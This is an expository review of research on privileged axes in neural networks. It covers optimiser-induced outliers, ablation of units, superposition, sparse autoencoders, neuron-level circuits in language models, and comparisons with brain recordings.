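Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help a network perform its task. They trained 100 AlexNet networks and 80 smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective included the soft-matching score between one layer and the corresponding layer of a reference network. Some networks were trained to maximise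 this score and others to minimise it.

At every layer, the networks trained towards the reference classified images more accurately than those trained away from it (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The reported statistics imply 20 networks per layer, presumably ten trained in each direction. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes improve performance in networks with nonlinear activation functions.

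The gap could also arise because the penalty harms the features a network learns. A soft-matching score depends on geometry as well as axes, so a network can lower it by learning different or worse features instead of rotating good ones. A network that has to avoid every tuning curve in a successful reference may have few useful features left. Networks trained towards the reference may also have had an unfair advantage, since a trained network's responses give them extra information about the task, which could matter in a run of only 20 epochs.

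The conference abstract reports no networks trained without the alignment term. If such networks performed as well as those trained towards the reference, the gap between networks trained towards it and away from it would reflect the harm of training away. A second useful control would train networks to match the reference's geometry, as measured by CKA, without rewarding unit-by-unit matches. If these networks did as well, the particular axes would not explain the benefit.

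### The optimiser and the residual stream

Some dimensions of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other, although in theory its axes should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual dimensions had such outliers.

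They measured the effect with kurtosis, computed across the dimensions of the stream for each token. If features point in random directions, the values should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of about 3. One value 20 times the typical size, among 1,280 otherwise normal ones, raises the kurtosis to about 74. Random rotation spreads that value over all the dimensions and brings the kurtosis back to about 3, as it did in the model.

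Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time:

- They changed the normalisation so that it treated all directions alike. The outliers remained.
- They rotated the finished model's residual stream to see whether rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic made the original axes better. The loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed.
- They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, but the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3.

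In one of the models with built-in rotations, all the layers shared a single rotation, and the outliers reappeared when the researchers viewed the activity in the coordinates that the layers used. When each layer had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained. The outliers therefore seem to form along the coordinates in which the weights are stored, mainly when all the layers share those coordinates.

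That pointed to Adam, the optimiser. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been:

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight i, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. If the first gradient is (1, 0), Adam takes a step of length η along the first axis. If a gradient of the same length points diagonally, at (0.71, 0.71), both weights change by η, and the step is about 1.41 times as long. Ordinary gradient descent would take steps of the same length in both cases. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after eliminating other explanations, but didn't test it directly.

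In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although both models reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

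Replacing the optimiser changes more than its treatment of the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) offers a closer comparison, using a version of Adam that computes its running averages in a rotated basis, and reports that this nearly eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) kept Adam but increased ε, so that the scaling varied less from weight to weight. This also reduced the outliers, as did lower learning rates.

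However, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space. Such a rotation can mix weights from unrelated parts of the network, whereas Elhage and colleagues changed only the coordinates in which layers exchange information. Adam may therefore depend on how the weights are arranged even if the model doesn't need preferred axes in its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues regard those axes as a side effect of training.

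High kurtosis shows that a model's axes are special within that model, but not that another model has matching axes. De Varda and colleagues found a gap between native and rotated axes even after excluding tokens with extreme activity, so outliers can't fully explain shared axes. A more direct test would be to train pairs of models with SGD and see whether the gap disappears.

*What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) used units from image models to predict one person's fMRI responses. In some vision transformers, a small share of the native units predicted the responses much better than the same share of randomly rotated units, even though the layers didn't end in a nonlinear function. The effect was stronger in models trained without labels or with image captions than in models of the same design trained to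 classify ImageNet photographs. Robinson and Bonner suggest the optimiser as a possible cause, but the training tasks also differed, so their comparison doesn't isolate it.

### Moving the axes with a new activation function

Activation functions can create preferred axes without Adam. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed functions that act along chosen directions instead of the neurons' own axes. In one 24-neuron layer, the function applied tanh, which squashes large values, along 48 other directions.

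Bird used these functions in autoencoders trained on small images. To avoid introducing other preferred directions, he used gradient descent with momentum, no normalisation, and starting weights that favoured no direction. He also left out the activation function just before the layer he examined, so that it couldn't force the activity into a particular shape.

He then swept a narrow cone through the space of activity and counted how many of the layer's responses fell inside it. After training, but not before, the count rose as the cone passed the directions built into the activation function. When the function acted along axes other than the neurons' own, activity didn't cluster around the neurons' axes. Neurons in ordinary networks may therefore be special only because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

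The clustering was uneven. Nearly 90% of the responses fell inside the cone at some orientations, but in many planes the count stayed close to zero. Bird's networks were also small, and he measured where activity gathered within each network without testing whether separate networks used the same directions in the same way.

A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), points out that the first study lacked a comparison with activation functions that have no preferred directions. Such functions exist. One example changes only the length of the layer's activity vector x:

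$$f(x)=\tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Rotating x before applying this function gives the same result as rotating afterwards, because rotation doesn't change the length of x. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops functions of this kind, which don't single out any neuron. A network that uses them is nonlinear but lacks the usual reason for its hidden axes to matter, so it would make a good control in a rotation test.

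### Removing single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation, setting a unit's activity to zero, to test whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6.

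Selective units weren't more important than other units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a larger ImageNet network.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, those that performed better on new images depended less on single units. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they acknowledged that their selectivity score misses units with a little information about many classes, and that they hadn't tested selectivity for features such as textures or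 object parts.

A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that average accuracy had not shown much of the damage. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A 50-point fall in one class lowers the average over 365 equally common classes by only 0.14 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

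Zhou and colleagues also compared removing units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, they rotated a layer's activity, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and reversed the rotation. Removing a unit usually reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. This is evidence that the network uses its native axes differently from random directions, which ablating units alone couldn't show.

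Small groups of units can matter even more. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, identified the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose individual removal most harmed a network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places:

| Units kept in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
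|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

They chose the units using training images and tested them on new images, so chance effects in the selection can't explain the drop. The pattern was similar on average across all 365 classes.

### Training without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network suddenly loses a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. They also trained networks without the term, the control missing from the abstract by Srivastava and colleagues.

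In ResNet18, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% when the reward for it was strong enough. The unaltered network was a necessary baseline, because comparing the two kinds of altered network only with each other would have shown a difference in accuracy but not that one change helped and the other did harm.

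To check whether the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from individual units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last layers, so the same selectivity hadn't just moved to other axes. The study measured selectivity only for whole classes, and a network with few units selective for cats may still rely on units selective for fur or edges.

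Selective units may also matter at some stages of training but not others. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that selectivity in the early and intermediate layers of ResNet-50 rose sharply in the first epochs and then fell. Suppressing it from the start made the network significantly worse, but waiting until the fifth epoch to suppress it made little difference. Ablating units at the end of training would not reveal this temporary role.

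### Importance and recurrence

A unit can recur in other networks without being important on its own. Even if every network trained on a task learns the unit, a network with two copies may be unharmed by the removal of either, because the other still does the same job. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier evidence that removing two units together often does more damage than removing each alone does in total, as such redundancy would cause.

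A unit can also be important without recurring across training runs. In a linear network with no spare hidden units, removing any one of them may damage the output. But another training run will usually produce different units, because the hidden layer's axes are arbitrary.

Testing for recurrence therefore requires a second network. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of one design and used three of them to learn to predict, from a unit's selectivity, which class its removal would harm most. The predictions were right for about 38% of units in the other two copies, far above chance for 365 classes, so the link between selectivity and importance carried over to new networks. The researchers didn't check whether the units had counterparts there.

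Nandan and colleagues tested both properties in GPT-2 Small. Removing all the feed-forward neurons that recurred in another model, about 5% of the total, substantially changed GPT-2 Small's predictions. They report that removing all the non-recurring neurons had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that the model could make nearly the same predictions without 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is difficult to believe. The paper doesn't give the number of neurons in the control group.

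The layer could also explain the result, because removing recurring neurons from the first layer did far more damage than removing them from later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicates among the recurring neurons in GPT-2 models, and removing all the copies at once leaves none to compensate for the loss. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-recurring neurons with similar average activity from the same layers. Without that control, the experiment suggests that recurring neurons are important as a group, but not that recurrence makes a single neuron more important.

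## Whether units or learned directions carry interpretable content

Researchers may not know what a unit represents, even if it recurs across networks and a network depends on it. Many interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that correspond to something a person can name, such as a dog, a plural noun or the state of Texas. They disagree about whether these parts are single units or directions across many units.

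### Two early tests with opposite results

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image classifiers seemed no easier to interpret than random directions, which are random weighted sums of neurons. They picked out the images that most strongly activated each neuron or direction and judged them by eye. In both cases, the images tended to share a recognisable theme. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this finding among the observations that began the modern debate.

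Four years later, David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled regions by object, material, colour and so on. A unit counted as a concept detector if the areas where it was highly active overlapped enough with the regions that shared a label. Rotating a layer's activations removed most of its detectors but left the layer just as useful for classifying images.

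The difference in method may explain much of the disagreement, because a direction that mixes two features can look like a detector for one of them when judged by its strongest responses. Suppose a direction's response is 0.8 times the strength of a dog feature plus 0.6 times the strength of a car feature. Both strengths range from 0 to 1, and no image contains both features. Only dogs can produce a response above 0.6, so someone who sees just the top ten images will probably call the direction a dog detector. But if dogs and cars are equally common and their strengths are evenly distributed, 44% of the images with a response above 0.3 show cars.

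A count over a whole labelled dataset is less likely to mislead in this way, so Bau's result is the stronger evidence. But the method can find only concepts that someone has labelled.

### Three features in two units

Even in the native basis, many units respond to several things. The Alignment Forum post cites work from 2020 in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Superposition is one explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that each feature has its own direction in activity space and that the directions of active features add up. They argue that this suits neural networks because a later neuron can then pick out a feature in a single step. De Varda and colleagues cite Klindt and colleagues (2026) for another account of why features should take this form.

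Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. In this invented example, each row gives the units' responses when one feature is active at full strength:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can estimate each feature by taking the inner product of the response with that feature's direction. When only the dog feature is present, the estimates for dog, car and boat are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

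The scheme gives inaccurate estimates when features occur together. If a dog and a car appear in the same image, each gets an estimate of 0.5, half the true strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the response is zero. Superposition therefore works best for *sparse* features, which are rarely active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of the images that contain any of them contain only one.

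Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

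In this account, a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately makes features more likely to line up with individual units, while a shortage of units makes this less likely. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### The same features in different units

A second network could hold the same three features with the whole triangle turned by 45 degrees. A third could put dog and car at opposite ends of one axis and boat on the other:

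| Active feature | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (−0.97, 0.26) | (−1, 0) |
| Boat | (0.26, −0.97) | (0, −1) |

Both can recover any feature that occurs alone, as the first network can. But matching and geometry disagree about which of them is closer to the first:

| Compared with the first network | One-to-one matching by correlation | Linear CKA |
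|---|---|---|
| Second network | 0.71 | 1 |
| Third network | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The second network has the same geometry as the first but different tuning curves. In the third network, the distances change too. Each pair of features is 1.73 apart in the first network, but in the third, dog and car are 2 apart and boat is 1.41 from each of them. A rotation-invariant measure doesn't solve the problem, because it still depends on how the network packs its features.

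The effect on matching can be much stronger in larger populations. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla consider one system with a separate unit for each feature and another whose units each mix n features equally. The best match for a mixed unit has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks that differed only in random seed grouped the features differently. Almost every neuron's mix of shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with the most similar mix in the other network.

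Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the effect on geometry. Suppose two systems hold the same features, and these are uncorrelated and equally variable. With many stimuli, linear CKA is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

where $G_a$ and $G_b$ list the inner products between the feature directions in each system. RSA that correlates tables of inner products has the same limit. The score thus measures how similarly the two systems pack their features, even when the features are identical.

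If m units hold n features along independent random directions drawn from a normal distribution, their formula gives an expected score of about

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score only about 0.09, even though the features may all be recoverable. According to compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, recovering n features takes roughly $k\ln(n/k)$ units, up to a constant, when at most k features are active at once. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this is about 46.

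In simulations, pairs of systems that shared only some of their features sometimes scored as more similar than pairs that shared all of them but packed them more tightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike partly because they pack their features less tightly.

Independent random directions are the worst case, since networks with similar designs and training may pack features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some brain evidence supports this, because different people and animals have neurons with strikingly similar tuning. They also hold that when RSA and CKA give a low score, they correctly measure a difference in activity, even if the features are the same.

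### Separating the features before matching

If superposition hides a match, separating the features first should reveal it. Researchers usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one stimulus. Each feature has a direction, which training adjusts to make the rebuilt activity as accurate as possible.

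Longon and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of their small networks and applied soft matching to the learned features instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 with 32. They used autoencoders with random weights to control for the effect of having more, sparser units. With eight neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features.

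They then compared pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed in their random seed:

| Network | Layer | Effect on soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Intermediate | Fell |
| ResNet50 | Deep | Rose |
| Vision transformer | Intermediate | Rose |
| Vision transformer | Deep | Rose, by more than in the intermediate layer |

Longon and colleagues suggest that ResNet50's intermediate layer holds simpler features that need little separating, so the errors the autoencoder introduces outweigh the benefit.

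Linear regression also predicted a network's neurons better when the researchers used another network's learned features. Predictions of one person's fMRI responses to photographs improved by 13.9% with ResNet50 and by 3.5% with the vision transformer, and three other people showed similar patterns. But predicting one autoencoder's features from another's usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, which the researchers attribute partly to errors in both autoencoders.

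These gains don't prove that the networks already had the same features. An autoencoder's features are nonlinear functions of the neurons, so a regression on those features can fit relationships that a regression on the neurons can't. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be building new representations rather than separating existing ones.

A similar concern applies to Liu and colleagues' test on DINO and CLIP, two kinds of pretrained image model. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's learned features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. However, the training objective favoured this result, because the researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair together and rewarded them for rebuilding each model's activity from the other's features.

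### Different seeds, different features

Autoencoders have random starting weights too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same model, changing only the random seed. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features and was trained on one feed-forward block of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models.

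Comparing learned features across networks raises the same matching problem as comparing neurons. If two networks' features don't match, the networks themselves may differ, or the autoencoders may have split the same activity differently. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same network would show how much disagreement to expect from the method alone.

Consistency across seeds also depends on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, were less consistent than an older type that uses ReLU and a penalty on activity. Longon et al. and Liu et al. both used TopK autoencoders, so their matching scores may be lower than a more stable method would give. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat the learned features as a useful way to break down activity, rather than as the complete list of features the model uses.

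Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful interpretation. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an autoencoder with a different seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

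The unstable features still reflected something repeatable. In simulations with known features, autoencoders trained from different seeds could recover the small subspace containing a group of features, but they divided it into different features. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. One autoencoder might learn a direction for each day, and another might learn directions between neighbouring days. Their features wouldn't match one to one, but both sets would span the same plane. This resembles the small groups of matching channels that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers.

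### Circuits made of neurons

If learned features depend on the seed, how much do they improve on neurons? One way to compare them is to look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

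They scored each part's influence on the model's choice of verb, kept the most influential parts as the circuit, and replaced the activity of all the others with its average. A circuit is *faithful* if this replacement doesn't weaken the model's preference for the right verb. It is *complete* if averaging out the circuit itself removes that preference. About 200 of the model's feed-forward neurons, which number 14,336 in each of 32 layers, were enough to do almost perfectly on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller when equally faithful.

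Earlier studies found neurons much less suitable, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. First, those studies measured the output of each feed-forward block, after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves, just after the nonlinear function, made circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the theory that axes are more likely to matter where a nonlinear function acts on each unit. The second choice was how to estimate influence, and a better method closed the remaining gap.

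To see whether such circuits make sense to a person, the researchers asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The answer requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them with especially clear descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

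These interventions support the descriptions, because the output changed as the descriptions predicted. But the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 may be harder to describe. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's argument against superposition

Cammarata, who helped develop the original case for superposition, now argues that researchers misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

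The original example of superposition came from the same network. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in a way that let later neurons recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

Superposition implies that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Changing the architecture, with the same network size and training data, made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

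Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

It is hard to decide which inputs count as related, since a determined observer can find a link between almost any two. Cammarata acknowledges that this judgement, along with how many weak responses the observer includes, affects the estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center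 was also sceptical and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

### Descriptions that predict activity

A description is more convincing if it predicts responses that its author hasn't seen. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, had AI agents experiment on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in words. They then gave the descriptions to another model and tested what it could do with them:

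- It could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Its predictions of a neuron's strong responses, put in place of the real ones, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because it is usually about a different subject. A harder test would use passages on the same subject that don't activate the neuron. The other two results come from more demanding tests, though the second covers only strong responses.

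Tigges and colleagues argue that strong responses matter most. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. As inneratom-ai points out, this figure comes from a single model, and the test left one group of always-active neurons untouched. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several distinct roles, though usually few enough to list.

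Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons that each have an identifiable role.

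None of these studies shows that an interpretable neuron in one model has a counterpart in another. Gurnee and colleagues found close matches for only a few per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 models. Matching neurons across models could still help settle the argument about superposition. If networks pack features together arbitrarily, neurons from separate training runs should combine different features. The same combinations should recur more often if each neuron's role expands to cover related features.

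### Why a mixed unit can still beat a random direction

Two invented examples show how much better than a random direction a mixed unit can be, a possibility that de Varda and colleagues raise.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and holds 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal strength along perpendicular directions. A unit that responds equally to four of them has a correlation of 0.5 with each. A random direction mixes all 1,000, so its correlation with any one feature is typically about 0.03. Among 1,000 random directions, the best match for a given feature reaches about 0.10.

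Superposition reduces this advantage without removing it. Suppose the same 1,000 units hold 10,000 features, each spread equally over five units. Each unit then responds to about 50 features. If the features' directions cover the space evenly, the correlations with one feature are:

| Axis | Correlation with the feature |
|---|---|
| A typical random direction | 0.01 |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.03 |
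| One of the feature's five units | 0.14 |
| The feature's own direction | 0.32 |

De Varda and colleagues found the same ranking in the residual stream, where native axes matched linguistic features slightly better than random axes but much worse than the axes of a learned rotation. A single unit can therefore carry information about a feature even when a combination of units matches that feature better.

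## Evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether single neurons carry meaning. De Varda and colleagues describe two traditions in this debate. One treats neurons as detectors of particular features, as Hubel and Wiesel did for orientation in the visual cortex. Selective neurons also exist much further from the eyes, in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Some of these neurons fire for one particular person or object presented in several different formats.

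The other tradition studies patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Much of its support comes from *mixed selectivity*, the biological counterpart of polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several aspects of a task at once. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) and other researchers found many such neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques. Their tuning also shifts with context and task demands.

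### Mixed tuning and drifting tuning

Mixed selectivity doesn't necessarily lower a matching score. Suppose a task has two uncorrelated variables, such as the picture on the screen and the rule the monkey has to follow, and each neuron responds to a random weighted sum of the two. A single angle then describes each neuron's tuning. If one animal has 100 such neurons with randomly scattered angles, a neuron from another animal will usually have a match within about 2 degrees, with a correlation above 0.99. Semi-matching would give a nearly perfect score even though the axes are arbitrary.

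A rotation test would give the right answer here, because rotating one population produces another random set of angles and would hardly change the score. The score is high because the task has only two variables. With ten, the best of 100 partners would typically have a correlation of only about 0.7.

If tuning changes with the task, a match between two animals passively looking at pictures may disappear when they perform a task with the same pictures. Researchers could test this by giving each combination of picture and task its own row in the response matrix.

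In some brain regions, the tuning of individual neurons drifts over days or weeks, although the animal's behaviour stays the same. This makes it hard to assign a fixed meaning to a particular neuron, but the effect on a matching measure depends on the kind of drift. If neurons only exchange tuning curves, the population still contains the same set of curves, and the match between the first day and the last is perfect. If each neuron's new tuning is a mixture of several old ones, the match falls, while CKA can stay at 1.

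Comparing recordings from the same animal several weeks apart would distinguish these cases. It would also give a baseline, since we have little reason to expect a second animal to match the first better than the first matches itself.

### Axis coding and region coding

Vision researchers also use "axis" in another sense. A neuron shows *axis coding* if its response rises steadily along one direction in a space of visual features. Neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex encode faces and objects this way. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in 14 neurosurgical patients with implanted electrodes.

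The patients viewed 500 photographs from 50 categories, and the researchers used features from a pretrained neural network to predict the response at each recording channel. In the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, 41% of the visually responsive channels in the left hemisphere and 44% in the right showed axis coding. A model based on feature axes explained 63% of the variance across the responsive channels there, compared with 17% for a model based on object categories.

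Axis coding doesn't imply that the neurons' own axes are privileged. Let f be the list of a stimulus's features and $w_i$ the direction that neuron i prefers, so that its response is $w_i\cdot f$. A mixture of neurons with weights $q_i$ then responds with

$$\sum_i q_i\,(w_i\cdot f)=\Big(\sum_i q_iw_i\Big)\cdot f .$$

The mixture also shows axis coding, with its own preferred direction. Every unit in a rotated population would therefore pass the same test. The native axes would be special only if the preferred directions formed a recognisable pattern, such as clusters around the same few directions in every brain.

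Cao and colleagues report some clustering in the fusiform gyrus, where 60% of the axis-coding channels aligned best with a dimension running from natural to artificial objects. However, this dimension was also the first principal component of the network's features for these photographs, and their regression method favours directions along which the features vary strongly, so random mixtures of channels might show a similar preference. Repeating the count after rotating the channels would test this.

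The researchers found little axis coding in the medial temporal lobe, where single neurons responded to objects within a limited region of the feature space. Mixing two such neurons usually gives a unit that responds to two separate regions, so rotation would destroy this tuning. But these neurons are hard to match in practice, because a neuron that responds to a small region may respond to almost none of the photographs in an experiment.

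Many neurons in earlier visual areas are rarely silent. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons from the primary visual cortex of macaques and 394 from V4, an intermediate visual area. They trained "digital twins", neural networks that predict each neuron's responses, and kept the neurons whose twins were accurate enough (98% in the primary visual cortex and 52% in V4). They used the twins to estimate responses to 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could view.

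Many of these neurons had a steady baseline firing rate and fired above it for one feature and below it for another. Such neurons should be easier to match than sparse ones, because their responses vary over most images instead of a few. The choice between signed and absolute correlation also matters more for them, because two neurons may carry nearly the same information with opposite signs if the feature that excites one suppresses the other.

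Digital twins could also help researchers compare neurons in animals that never saw the same images. But the twins of all the neurons in an area shared most of their network, which could make the predicted tuning curves more alike than the real ones.

### Shared axes in sensory cortex

Khosla and colleagues tested directly whether brains share axes. They analysed several types of neural data from different brain systems, along with deep convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli, and found consistent axes in three kinds of comparison:

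- between individuals
- between networks with different designs and learning objectives
- between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense

The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covered both vision and hearing, according to De Varda and colleagues, who adapted its methods for language models. The native axes matched across systems better than randomly rotated axes did. In sensory cortex, as in vision networks, their match came much closer to that of the best possible rotation than it did in language models.

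De Varda and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect a gradient, with sensory systems at one end and language closer to mixed selectivity. They reason that a language system has to use the same units for word forms, grammar, meaning and reasoning. The same language areas of the human brain also support word meaning and syntax. But the two studies also examined different kinds of units. De Varda and colleagues used the residual stream, whereas convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit in every layer. A fairer comparison would use the feed-forward neurons of language models.

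Khosla and colleagues also report that the privileged axes have computational advantages. They need fewer active neurons, reduce the cost of downstream wiring, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. An invented example shows where the first two advantages could come from. Four neurons each respond to one category, and a rotation then spreads every category over all four:

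| Stimulus | Native responses | Rotated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
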